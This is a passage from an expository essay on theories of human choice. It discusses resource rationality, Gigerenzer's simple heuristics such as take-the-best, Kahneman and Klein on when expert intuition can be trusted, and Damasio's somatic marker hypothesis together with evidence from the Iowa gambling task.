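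In a commentary published alongside Lieder and Griffiths' article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs objected that the theory doesn't restrict which limits a model can assume. Researchers who study decisions assume that time is scarce, those who study memory assume that memory is scarce, and those who study language assume that people are saving effort in communication. Bates and his colleagues feared that this would lead to "just-so" stories, and proposed that every model should use the same kind of limit, a cap on how much information a system can carry. Lieder and Griffiths replied that being short of time is different from being short of memory, which seems right, and that they already require researchers to ground their assumptions in evidence or test them.

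Icard's better answer is that the rate that converts effort into utility must be the same for every procedure a person might use, which severely limits the excuses available. If each adjustment takes the woman who stopped after three effort equivalent to losing 11 points, then doubling the penalty for error should lead her to make six. If she still stops at three, the explanation is wrong, and changing the rate to fit her second choice would also change what the explanation implies about her first.

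This answer works for a particular model whose assumptions about cognitive limits a researcher has fixed in advance. It doesn't yet protect the general claim that people are resource-rational. Lieder and Griffiths admit that uncertainty about the mind's limits makes their models hard to refute in practice. They also accept that researchers may be publishing the analyses that make people look rational and leaving the rest unpublished, though they have seen no evidence of this. The title of Rahnev's commentary, *Resource-rational analysis versus resource-rational humans*, distinguishes the method from the claim about people. The analysis is a way to generate hypotheses, and it can be fruitful even if people often fall short of rationality. Lieder and Griffiths mostly defend the method, but they also make a claim about people when they say that our minds may prove "much more rational than we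 thought".

In the dice bet from the first view, most students backed the longer sequence of colours. With 20 rolls of the die, the shorter sequence had about a 12% chance of appearing and the longer one about 8%, so with a $25 prize, betting on the shorter one was worth only about a dollar more on average. The effort of working this out may not have been worth the extra dollar. But nobody measured that effort, so the students' choice is not yet evidence for or against resource rationality.

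Lieder and Griffiths use a similar argument to explain why people have such shallow ideas about subjects like astronomy. Little in most people's lives depends on astronomy, so a mind with limited resources should devote very little thought to it, even if its ideas are less accurate as a result. The argument implies that errors should be rarer and smaller where people have plenty of experience and a lot to lose, which researchers could check. Doctors who misjudge the probability of symptoms on a questionnaire are not a clear exception, because no patient suffers from their answers. If doctors made the same mistake as often on the ward, after years of feedback, that would be a serious problem for the theory.

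The book *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* begins by answering doubts about whether its theory can be refuted, but acknowledges that the best evidence for the theory's usefulness is yet to come, according to Ramamoorthy's (2026) review of the same name.

### Choosing how to choose

A second objection is that the theory leads to a regress. To use the best procedure, a person must first find out which one it is. Finding out takes thought, so she needs a good procedure for that, then a procedure for choosing that procedure, and so on, without ever reaching the original question.

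The problem also arises in models of the mind. People seem to plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings that leaves out irrelevant details. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that measuring exactly how good a simplified picture is requires comparing the plan it produces with one based on the full picture. A mind that searched for the best simplification this way would do more work than one that never simplified.

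Chen and colleagues propose instead that the mind builds its picture of a problem as it goes. It imagines the next step, looks for anything in the way, adds that object to the picture and continues, gradually forgetting objects it no longer needs. They tested this on existing data from experiments in which people planned routes through mazes. In two of the experiments, people could see only the central obstacle and had to move a mouse over the others to reveal them. The step-by-step model's predictions of which obstacles people would uncover correlated with what they did at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for a model in which people compare whole simplified pictures of the maze. The two models did almost equally well at predicting which obstacles people remembered. The tasks suited the step-by-step approach because only nearby objects mattered and people could look at the maze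 whenever they liked, neither of which applies to a decision such as whether to change careers.

In the anchoring example, too, a person doesn't need to know the best number of adjustments. She can follow the rule "stop when the last adjustment gained fewer points than it used up". If each adjustment uses up 2 points, she stops after 12 adjustments instead of 11 and loses less than a third of a point. But she has to notice how much each adjustment helped, which may be hard when nobody tells her the correct answer.

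Icard's general reply to the regress objection is that the formula is a way of assessing a mind from outside and doesn't require anyone to calculate. If the effort of working out how to think would outweigh the benefit, the formula implies that a person shouldn't do it. This answers the regress as an objection to the standard. Lieder and Griffiths' answer, that evolution and learning have already found the procedures, concerns whether people meet the standard, and it is more vulnerable. Icard cites work showing that finding the best procedure can be so hard computationally that we couldn't expect evolution to do it either. Lieder and Griffiths accept that evolution and learning have limits, and that people may need rough rules even for choosing between rough rules. So people's procedures are probably good where they or their ancestors have had a great deal of practice, but there is little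 reason to expect them to be optimal in unfamiliar or very complicated situations.

### What is worth wanting

The formula takes a utility function as given and provides no way to criticise it. Icard acknowledges that its verdicts are therefore conditional on a person's limits and on an assumption about what it means for things to go well for her. He lists several different things that utility might stand for, including a score set by an experimenter, the number of offspring an animal leaves, pleasure, the preferences that people's choices reveal, and what is objectively good for people. The same habit can be an excellent use of limited thought on one of these readings and a poor one on another.

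Lieder and Griffiths treat this flexibility as a merit. They say that spending thousands of hours on astrophysics can be resource-rational for someone who cares above all about advancing human knowledge, and that having serious misconceptions about the universe can be resource-rational for someone with no interest in astrophysics. They recommend always judging people's rationality relative to their own goals, and they agree with two commentators that the approach needs a principled theory of what utilities to assume. So the objection stands. But it applies equally to expected utility theory, which permits any coherent set of values, so a compulsive gambler who has found the quickest way to place his bets may be rational by both standards.

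The gap matters more here than it did for the old theory because Lieder and Griffiths attribute good procedures to evolution and learning. Evolution favours whatever helps an animal to leave descendants, and learning favours whatever has brought reward. A person may care about other things, such as keeping a promise that nobody else remembers. Even if researchers showed that one of her intuitions was the most efficient that evolution could have produced, they would still have to show that it serves her own ends before calling it a sound use of her time.

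## Third view: simple rules and trained intuition can beat calculation

A woman looking for a flat cannot compare all the flats she might rent this year, because most are not on the market yet. But she can decide what would be good enough, such as two bedrooms within half an hour of work, and take the first flat that qualifies. Herbert Simon called this satisficing, a Northumbrian word for satisfying. If nothing suitable turns up for weeks, she can lower her standard.

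The second view would explain satisficing mainly as a way to save effort. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) points out that Simon also thought the nature of the task mattered. Chess, for example, has a best sequence of moves, but finding it would take more computation than any player or computer can do. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes the bolder claim that people sometimes predict better by ignoring information, and that this would be true even if thinking took no time or effort.

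The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote that a person catching a ball behaves as if he had solved a set of differential equations, much as Friedman said of the billiard player. Experiments suggest that fielders do something simpler. Once the ball is high in the air, a fielder can fix his eyes on it, start running, and adjust his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. He then reaches the spot where the ball comes down without calculating where it is or accounting for wind and spin. Pilots have a similar rule: if a destination stays still in the windshield, the plane will reach it. Şimşek and Buckmann, in *Learning From Small Samples*, describe how the crew of an airliner that lost both engines over New York in January 2009 used this rule to decide whether they could get back to the airport. The airport did not stay still in the windshield, so they landed on the Hudson River.

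### Why ignoring information can help

The walker with the umbrella knew the probability of rain. Gigerenzer is mostly interested in cases where nobody knows the probabilities and people have to learn from a limited number of examples. Statisticians divide the error of a prediction made this way into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose many people use the same method of prediction, but each has learned from a different sample of experience. Bias is the gap between their average prediction and the truth. Variance measures how widely their predictions scatter around that average. Noise is the unpredictability that no method can remove.

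For example, suppose the true value is 10. With one method, everybody predicts 8. The bias is 2 and the variance is 0, so the error (leaving out noise) is 4. With another method, half the people predict 7 and half predict 13. Their average is 10, so there is no bias, but the variance is 9, which makes the error 9, more than twice that of the first method.

Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same thing with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves to random samples of 30 observations, using formulas that ranged from simple ones with few bends to complicated ones with many. The more bends a formula allowed, the better its curve matched the sample. But predictions of temperatures outside the sample improved only up to a fairly simple formula (a polynomial of degree 4) and then got worse. The more flexible curves had overfitted the data, meaning they followed chance variation in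 the sample as well as the seasons.

A bigger sample reduces variance because chance errors tend to cancel out. The argument for simple methods is therefore strongest when people have little experience and the world is noisy.

### Which city is larger?

Take-the-best is a heuristic for judging which of two things is greater in some respect. It uses cues, which are facts that tend to correlate with the answer. A cue's validity is the proportion of correct answers it gives when it distinguishes the two things. Suppose a person knows of ten pairs of cities in which only one city has a top-league football team. If the city with the team is the larger in nine of those pairs, the cue has a validity of 0.9.

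The rule has three parts. Look at the cues in order of validity. Stop at the first one that distinguishes the two cities. Choose the city it favours. Here is an invented example:

| Cue | Validity | Ashby | Barton | Carford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-league football team | 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| University | 0.8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| International airport | 0.7 | No | Yes | No |

To compare Ashby with Barton, the person looks only at football and chooses Ashby. When she compares Ashby with Carford, both have a team, so she moves on to the university and chooses Carford without looking at the airports.

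Two other rules favour Barton over Ashby. Tallying, which counts the cues on each side, favours Barton by two to one, and adding up the cues' validities does so by 1.5 to 0.9. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) still treats take-the-best and these two rules as the three standard models of how people choose. It places take-the-best at one extreme because no number of weaker cues can outweigh the first one that distinguishes the options.

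Take-the-best ignores weaker cues once a stronger one favours an option, which does no harm if the weaker cues combined could not change the answer. If the best weights for the three cues were 4, 2 and 1, the first would always outweigh the other two together (4 against 3), and take-the-best would agree with the weighted sum every time. It can err when several weaker cues together outweigh a stronger one.

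### How well the rule predicts

Gigerenzer's group tested take-the-best on 20 sets of real data, covering questions such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They compared it mainly with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weights the cues to best fit the known cases. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the average results, including those for a fourth method that works like take-the-best but goes through the cues in random order.

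| Method | Average number of cues used | Correct on the data it learned from | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| One cue, random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression did best on the cases it was fitted to but lost its lead on new ones, as expected from the argument about variance. When Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked experienced decision theorists to guess the result, they consistently expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression. The random-order method did considerably worse than take-the-best, so it helps to know which cues to look at first as well as to ignore most of them.

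Nick Chater and three colleagues later compared take-the-best with more powerful methods, including a neural network, on the city-population problem. They found that it matched or beat all of them when it learned from up to 40% of the cities, but fell behind when it learned from more. Brighton objected that they had tested each method partly on the cities it had learned from, which rewards overfitting. When he tested the methods only on new cities, take-the-best beat the others at every sample size.

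The rule has done less well in larger comparisons. Şimşek and Buckmann used 63 data sets, on subjects from ecology to sport, and trained each method on half of the objects in each. On the rest, logistic regression, which predicts which of two answers is right, averaged 74.7% correct and decision trees 74.6%. Take-the-best averaged 74.3%, one cue used alone 73.4%, and tallying 72.5%. Tallying did best when there were very few examples to learn from. *Decision Heuristics for Comparison* (2017) compared simple rules with some of the strongest machine-learning methods on 56 data sets, and found that the simple rules were on average a few percentage points behind the best method.

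The amount of data seems to matter a great deal. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) tested a version of the rule on four data sets, and it beat logistic regression on three of them. On the fourth, which was much larger, regression won except with the smallest training sample. So simple rules beat calculation in some settings, but not in general. Still, a person who looks at two or three facts can usually do about as well as a statistician who weighs them all.

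The rule seems to succeed because it ignores how the cues relate to each other. If most cities with a football team also have a university, the university adds little information once someone knows about the team. A more thorough method would account for this by recalculating each cue's validity among the pairs that earlier cues had failed to separate. But fewer pairs remain at each step, so the new estimates become less reliable. Gigerenzer and Brighton found that take-the-best did only about as well as its rivals when the cues were ordered this way. Ignoring these relations does not always help, though, since the thorough version did better in an artificial environment with unrelated cues.

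This doesn't quite show that ignoring information is a good idea. Gigerenzer and Brighton also cite ridge regression, which can keep every cue but deliberately makes the weights smaller than the data suggest. Like take-the-best, it accepts some bias in exchange for less variance, and it often predicts better than unbiased methods. Both methods predict well because they make a strong assumption in advance, and ignoring cues is only one way to do that. Take-the-best keeps its assumption however much evidence comes in, which is probably why it tends to predict less well than competing methods when data are plentiful.

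### Choosing the right rule

A person with many simple rules also needs to know when to use each one. Gigerenzer and Brighton admit that psychologists are far from fully understanding how people do this, although what a person remembers limits which rules they can use. A tennis fan who has heard of only one of two players can predict that the one she recognises will win. This rule predicted Wimbledon matches in 2003 and 2005 at least as well as the official rankings did. A fan who knows both players needs another rule, such as take-the-best. When a person has no idea which cues are most valid, it is safer to wait until two of them favour the same option.

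Each rule on its own makes exact predictions, though researchers could explain anything if they were free to pick a rule after seeing what people did. Gigerenzer and Brighton complain that the first view often doesn't make exact predictions. Its supporters have used judgment by resemblance to explain why people believe red is less likely after a run of reds at roulette, and also why they believe a basketball player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again. An explanation that covers both a pattern and its opposite rules nothing out. This criticism is fair for those two beliefs but weaker for the Linda problem, where Tversky and Kahneman measured resemblance separately.

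### Fire commanders and nurses

In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how the commanders of firefighting crews decide what to do when they have no time to compare plans. The commanders usually considered only one option, fewer than the two the researchers had expected.

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describe how a fire commander decides what to do. He recognises the kind of fire he is facing, which brings a plausible action to mind, and he imagines carrying it out. If it seems to work, he does it. If he sees a problem, he changes the plan, and if he can't easily fix it, he moves on to the next most plausible action. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision. It resembles satisficing, because the commander takes the first option that passes, but his experience brings good options to mind first. It combines intuition, in recognising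 the fire, with deliberation, in imagining the action.

Beth Crandall and a colleague studied nurses in a newborn intensive care unit. Some nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. The researchers went through particular cases with them in detail and identified a range of signs. Some of these had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall later confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and created a course to teach the signs to new staff. This is good evidence that the nurses had learned to recognize real signs of infection. Knowing how far to trust their hunches would also require counting the babies who worried a nurse but turned out to be well.

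In *Hunches that matter*, a philosophical analysis of intuition in medicine, Jacobs (2025) argues that a clinician's sense that something is wrong should work together with deliberation. The hunch picks out what deserves attention and creates an urge to act, and the clinician can then check the hunch against the evidence and professional guidelines. This division of labour is sensible, but clinicians still need some way to tell which hunches deserve attention.

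### When to trust an expert

Kahneman's experience was very different. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure about the next candidate.

He and Klein spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed, and published their conclusions in 2009. To their surprise, they mostly agreed. They decided that skilled intuition requires two conditions:

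1. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues to what is happening or what will happen next.
2. The person must have had a proper chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, and a commander who has seen many fires may have learned to recognize it. A stock trader may have just as much experience, but if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it, so he has no reliable cues to learn. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise hold that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

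Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a feeling that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue but did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and made his own predictions come true.

An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the two conditions hold. People feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy, and they can't tell by introspection whether a thought came from skill or from a rough heuristic. The same person can also be skilled at one task and not at a related one. Auditors who are good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud.

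Simple rules are often more accurate than trained intuition. Kahneman and Klein report a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with those of a formula. The formula was more accurate in 63 studies, the experts in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65. In another study, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. The researcher fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements, and it was almost always more accurate than the clinician. The formula had no extra information, but it applied the same weights every time, while clinicians often judge the same case differently on different days.

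Kahneman and Klein conclude that formulas outperform experts mainly where the cues are weak, and they see no sign in these studies that experts miss strong cues. Simple rules therefore have their greatest advantage over people in noisy environments, which is also where intuition is least trustworthy. A fire commander has good reason to trust his intuition at an ordinary house fire, but much less reason at a skyscraper fire with damage he has never seen before.

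### Is skill calculation at all?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that accounts of this kind still treated skill too much like calculation. In *Mind over Machine*, a 1986 book written with his brother Stuart, he argued that only beginners follow rules. A learner driver changes gear at the speed her instructor told her to, while an experienced driver responds to the whole situation at once without applying any rule, even unconsciously. He thought that when researchers ask experts for their rules, the experts can only recall the ones they needed as beginners.

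Some evidence fits this description of skill. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton, expert golfers putt better when they have only three seconds than when they can take as long as they want, and novices do not. But Crandall's findings about the nurses are a problem for Dreyfus, because some of the signs they used weren't in the literature and so could not have been rules left over from their training.

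Simon replied that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Something in the situation matches a pattern in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. He and a colleague estimated that a chess master can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Kahneman and Klein accept his definition and compare a nurse who sees that a baby is ill to a small child who recognises a dog. The child can't list the features that distinguish dogs from cats, but she responds to them.

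AlphaGo Zero's network suggests good moves without consulting any list of principles, yet everything it does is arithmetic. So an expert's brain may still be computing even if she can't state a rule or find one by introspection. But this reply to Dreyfus succeeds partly because it uses "computation" in a broad sense. Dreyfus was mainly criticizing programs that reason from explicit rules, and he was right that skilled people need not think that way.

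### Giving up the optimum

Resource rationality is compatible with much of this. If take-the-best predicts better than regression and takes less effort, it has a higher value on Lieder and Griffiths' formula, so they can recommend it. The evidence refutes only the assumption that a quick rule must be less accurate.

The underlying disagreement is about whether rationality means choosing the best procedure. Todd and Gigerenzer reject that standard even when it allows for people's limits. One of their reasons is that a person would have to calculate the best time to stop searching. This is a form of the regress objection, so Icard's reply also answers it.

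Todd and Gigerenzer's other reason applies to the researcher too. To identify the best procedure, she needs to know how likely each outcome is and how much it matters. In many real situations nobody knows this, and different assumptions imply different optimal procedures. If she guesses wrong, the procedure she chooses may do worse than a rough rule. The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel prize for working out the optimal way to spread money across investments, but he divided his own retirement savings equally between the options. A later study trained 14 optimising methods on ten years of stock data and tested them on seven investment problems. None consistently earned more than equal division.

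Gigerenzer therefore proposes ecological rationality, the view that a rule is rational if it succeeds in the environment where people use it. Researchers can test this by comparing rules with each other, without knowing the optimum. But a rule can succeed by this standard and still break the requirement of consistent choice. Suppose the woman looking for a flat has found three, and scores each from 1 to 3, with 3 the best:

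| | Rent | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Flat B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Flat C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If she compares them in pairs by tallying, she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle like the one with tea, coffee and juice. In principle, she would pay a small fee to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to get A back.

For a defender of expected utility, this is enough to reject the rule. Gigerenzer could reply that nobody is offering her those swaps, and that tallying may serve her well in most of the choices she actually faces. That reply is reasonable for city populations, because a census shows which answers are right. It is harder to defend for flats, because whether tallying has served her well depends on which flat is best for her, and her circular choices can't show which one that is.

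## Fourth view: emotion does part of the work of valuing

The woman choosing between three flats had already scored them for rent, size and location. Tallying can combine those scores, but it can't supply them, or tell her how much a long journey home will bother her in February. The neurologist Antonio Damasio concluded that people get this kind of information partly from emotion, and that someone who can't use her emotions will choose badly however well she reasons. On this fourth view, people judge what an option is worth partly by how they feel about it, so a model of choice that leaves out feelings is incomplete even as an account of choosing well.

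### Patients who could reason but not decide

Damasio studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) describes one of them, known as Elliot, who lost this region on both sides of his brain after a tumour. His attention and working memory were normal, and he still knew how people ought to behave towards each other. But he couldn't plan ahead and tended to choose unsuitable friends and business partners. He and similar patients also had difficulty expressing and feeling emotions, and Damasio suspected this explained their bad decisions.

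In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes a patient with this kind of damage who had to choose between two dates for his next appointment. The man spent almost half an hour going through reasons for and against each one, including other engagements and the likely weather. When somebody finally told him to come on the second date, he said that was fine. But his calm had helped him drive to the laboratory over icy roads. Other drivers braked in panic and skidded, while he steered through.

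Damasio called his explanation the somatic marker hypothesis (*soma* is Greek for body). When a choice turns out badly, the person's heart may race or her stomach tighten, and her brain learns to associate this reaction with the option she chose. The next time she considers that option, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex brings back the reaction, or a simulation of it inside the brain, and the unpleasant feeling puts her off, sometimes before she knows why. She can then reason carefully about the few options that remain. Someone without these learned reactions has to analyse every option, so she either dithers or chooses options that other people would dismiss at once.

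### Four decks of cards

Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara and others at the University of Iowa designed a game, now known as the Iowa gambling task, to test the hypothesis. The player is given $2,000 in play money and four decks that look identical. She draws 100 cards, one at a time, choosing any deck she likes each time, without knowing when the game will end. Every card wins money, but some also carry a penalty. The experimenter tells her that some decks are worse than others and that she needs to avoid the worst ones.

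| Deck | Win on every card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Someone who drew only from A and B would lose about $2,500 over the whole game, which is more than the loan, while drawing only from C and D would win about $2,500. The researchers made the penalties irregular so that players could not easily calculate these totals and would have to rely on something else.

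In the first experiment, which Bechara and his colleagues published in 1994, 44 healthy people gradually moved towards C and D, but six patients with ventromedial damage preferred A and B to the end. Elliot played several times and never improved. The patients also did badly at a later version in which the good decks had larger immediate losses but even larger delayed gains. They seemed unable to let later consequences influence their choices. Simple greed for big wins or indifference to penalties would not explain both results.

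The researchers then measured skin conductance, which rises briefly when a person sweats. Seven patients and 12 healthy players all responded after wins and losses. The healthy players also began to respond before they drew a card, and more strongly before choosing from A or B. The patients did not develop this anticipatory response.

In a third experiment, Bechara and his colleagues stopped the game every ten draws to ask players what they thought was going on. The ten healthy players began to sweat before risky draws and to choose better while they still reported no hunch about which decks were bad. Three of them never fully worked out the game but still played normally, while three of the six patients did work it out and still chose badly. If the results are right, a person can know which option is better without this knowledge much affecting what she does.

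### Did the players already know?

The claim that the body recognises a bad deck before the player does depends on how thoroughly the experimenters asked players what they knew. In *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis* (2004), Tiago Maia and James McClelland used much more detailed questions and found that healthy players who were choosing well almost always knew enough about the decks to explain their choices. Somatic markers could also have been present, but they were no longer needed to explain how the players chose.

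Dunn and colleagues made this one of their main criticisms. They also thought the skin measurements were ambiguous. Decks A and B have much bigger penalties than C and D, so a response before drawing from them could be a reaction to risk rather than a judgement that the deck is bad. It could even be a feeling about a choice the player has already made. They also found little evidence that signals from the body cause good choices. Damasio can reply that the brain sometimes simulates a bodily reaction, but this makes the hypothesis much harder to test, because a player with no measurable reaction may still have a simulated one.

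Another possible explanation for the patients' failures is that they mainly have trouble abandoning a preference after it stops paying off. In the standard game, the big wins in the bad decks, A and B, come before the big losses, so everyone prefers those decks at first and has to change their mind later. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in a 2005 study so that losses from the bad decks appeared early, patients with ventromedial damage did about as well as healthy people. This explanation also fits Rolls (2025), *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, which attributes this kind of rapid relearning to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region that overlaps with the area Damasio studied.

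### Sweating before a draw

By 2019 there were enough studies of healthy players for two meta-analyses. Across 15 studies, people with stronger anticipatory skin responses tended to choose better, but the correlation was only 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in performance. In eight studies that tested the idea more directly, by comparing responses before good and bad draws, the correlation was 0.10. Two small studies by the same pair of researchers found much larger differences than the rest, and the spread of results suggested that some studies with null findings were never published.

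The larger of the two correlations is also problematic because it compares players with each other, while Damasio's hypothesis is about what happens within one player from draw to draw. A player who sweats more than others throughout the game may simply be paying more attention. To address this, Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, reanalysed the draws of 49 people who had played the standard game in an earlier study, separating each player's average response from the variation around it.

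An unusually strong response (one standard deviation above the player's own average) raised her odds of choosing a risky deck by 14%, which would take a 50% chance to about 53%. The effect seemed to be confined to roughly the first 30 draws, but the evidence that it changed during the game was inconclusive (p = 0.07). A player's average response did not reliably predict her choices.

Duplessis-Marcotte and colleagues consider this consistent with the hypothesis. They suggest that the response is at first an implicit warning, and that it may steer people towards the safer decks once they have some idea of how the decks work. But it would be odd for a warning to come before *more* risky choices. The simpler interpretation is that people sweat because they are nervous about taking a risk.

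The claim that bodily signals guide people to good options before they know which ones are good has fairly weak support. There is much stronger evidence that damage to this part of the brain impairs everyday decisions without impairing intelligence, and Dunn and his colleagues also found reasonable support for the wider network of brain areas that Damasio proposed. The evidence still supports the idea that the brain has to learn how much things matter as well as what is true about them, and that it learns how much they matter partly through systems it also uses for emotion.

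Those systems don't always improve decisions. In 2005, Baba Shiv and his colleagues gave people $20 and 20 chances to invest a dollar on a coin toss. A win paid $2.50 and a loss paid nothing, so investing returned $1.25 on average, more than the dollar it cost. Patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion invested in about 84% of rounds, while healthy people invested in only about 58% and ended up with less money. The healthy people were especially reluctant to invest after losing a toss, although one toss doesn't affect the next.

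### What a feeling measures

Rolls defines emotions as states that people enter when they receive a reward or a punishment, or when an expected one fails to arrive. On his account, people feel frustration or sadness when an expected reward doesn't come, and relief when an expected punishment doesn't. These feelings help them learn what to do. For example, someone who learns to associate the sight of a food with its taste comes to find the sight pleasant, and this pleasure motivates her to find out how to get the food. Rolls adds that emotion fades when an action becomes a habit, because the person no longer needs to represent the goal.

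If feelings help people learn what things are worth, it should be possible to work out what the feelings depend on. Suppose a woman wins $2 on a bet. She had expected $3, and would have won $5 if she had bet the other way. There are at least three ways to work out how pleased she should be:

- reward: 2
- reward compared with what she expected: 2 − 3 = −1
- reward compared with what she gave up: 2 − 5 = −3

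Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues tested all three in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning* (2026). Affective valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is, and reinforcement learning means using rewards to learn which actions to repeat. In their first study, students chose repeatedly between two abstract images and won or lost up to $5 on each choice. They saw the outcomes of both images and regularly rated how they felt. The analysis covered 79 of the 101 students because the others' data did not meet quality standards.

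All three quantities affected the ratings. Comparison with expectation accounted for about 50% of the pattern, comparison with the other image for 24%, and the reward itself for 18%. A second study of 191 people found the same three influences, but reward accounted for 71%. The wording of the question may explain the change. The students had rated their general mood, while people in the second study rated how the image or its payment made them feel, which probably drew attention to the money. The studies therefore show that expectations affect feelings, but not how much they do in ordinary life.

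The third study, with 421 people, tested whether feelings affect choices separately from money. Each image paid five cents, took five cents away or did nothing. A box at the top of the screen showed a win or loss of $2. Whichever image a person chose, she had a 50% chance of getting that image's payment and a 50% chance of getting the amount in the box.

People felt worse about an image's payment when they had just missed a $2 win, and they became less likely to choose that image again. In the statistical model, the feelings that followed an image predicted later choices more strongly than the money it paid (0.51 against 0.29, on a common scale). Even the part of people's ratings that the model couldn't explain helped predict their choices.

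This is a problem for the rationalist model. Avoiding the image would do nothing to prevent the disappointment, because the box had nothing to do with the image. A defender could reasonably say that five cents plus disappointment is a worse outcome than five cents alone, but that wouldn't justify avoiding the image. People seem to have blamed the image for bad luck. They didn't know that all the images had the same odds, so the mistake did no harm here, but the same habit could do harm elsewhere.

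Another possible objection is that the feeling had no effect. People could have compared the payment with the box, and this comparison might have determined both their rating and their next choice. Parr and colleagues reply that a comparison that determines how someone feels is already part of her emotional response. That is a reasonable way to use the word "emotion", but it makes their conclusion easier to reach. The experiment does not show that people would have chosen differently if they had made the same comparison and felt nothing.

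### Narrowing the options and noticing trouble

Damasio thought emotion helps by reducing the number of options a person has to think about. Schreiber and Hallquist (2026), in *Neural Bases of Affect-Based Impulsivity*, argue that it does this partly by changing the person's goals. They imagine a woman called Ada, who is trying to fix the television when she gets into an argument with her boyfriend. She feels ashamed, and now wants to get rid of that feeling more than she wants to watch her programme. She therefore considers different actions, such as having a drink, trying to calm herself with deep breathing, or going home to talk things through.

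Emotion may help someone choose by leaving her with less to consider, but this narrowing can also remove the best option. When Ada imagines going home, she pictures them both shouting but not how they might make up afterwards, so she goes to a bar instead. In their review of research on emotion and impulsive behaviour, Schreiber and Hallquist propose that strong negative emotions weaken people's ability to plan several steps ahead and make immediate rewards more tempting.

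A milder unpleasant feeling may instead start people thinking. Something has to prompt a person to check her first answer, and it can't always be deliberation, because she would already have to be deliberating. Cortial, Prado and Caparos argue in *Reconceptualizing Metacognitive Experience in Dual-Process Reasoning* that this trigger is emotional. Other psychologists have described it as a sense of being right, wrong or uncertain, but have mostly ignored that such states feel good or bad.

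*Why thinking hard feels bad* (Petrova, 2026) describes two experiments in which the three researchers tested this idea. They asked people whether arguments were logically valid. In some of the arguments, such as the one about walking whales, logic conflicted with belief. In the first experiment, people had ten seconds for each argument. When logic and belief conflicted, they made more mistakes and felt more blocked, confused and uncomfortable.

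In the second experiment, people answered within three seconds, rated how doubtful and restless they felt, and then saw the argument again with no time limit. Those who felt more doubt took longer the second time, were more likely to say they had reflected, and changed their answer more often. People with only mild doubt tended to think briefly and then keep their first answer, as if they were looking for a justification.

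Physical measurements provide some support. De Neys, Moyens and Vansteenwegen recorded skin conductance while people judged similar arguments, and it rose for everyone when belief and logic conflicted. But a difficult argument could make people uncomfortable and make them think for longer without the discomfort causing the extra thinking. To show that it does, researchers would have to change the feeling but keep the argument the same. *What makes us think it through?* comes closer, with four experiments on about 1,200 people in which the researchers manipulated feedback on problems such as the bat and ball. It presents the results as evidence for a link between confidence and deliberation.

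Low confidence isn't necessarily an emotion, though, and *Increasing conflict between intuitions triggers deliberation* gives a rival account of what makes people deliberate. *Emotion Beyond Bias* accepts that people monitor their thinking partly through feelings, such as a sense that an answer came easily, but calls the idea that these feelings originate in the body conjectural. The case that doubt triggers deliberation is promising, but it gives little support to the somatic marker hypothesis.

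### Can a feeling be right?

In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), whose title is a reply to Haidt's, the philosopher Peter Railton argues that the brain's emotional systems build up expectations about the benefits and risks of a situation, compare them with what happens, and adjust. A feeling can therefore be a response to good reasons even if the person can't say what they are, and it can improve with experience. This claim is bolder than those above. Someone could accept them and still think that feelings only provide information for reasoning, as a thermometer reading does, and are not themselves responses to reasons.

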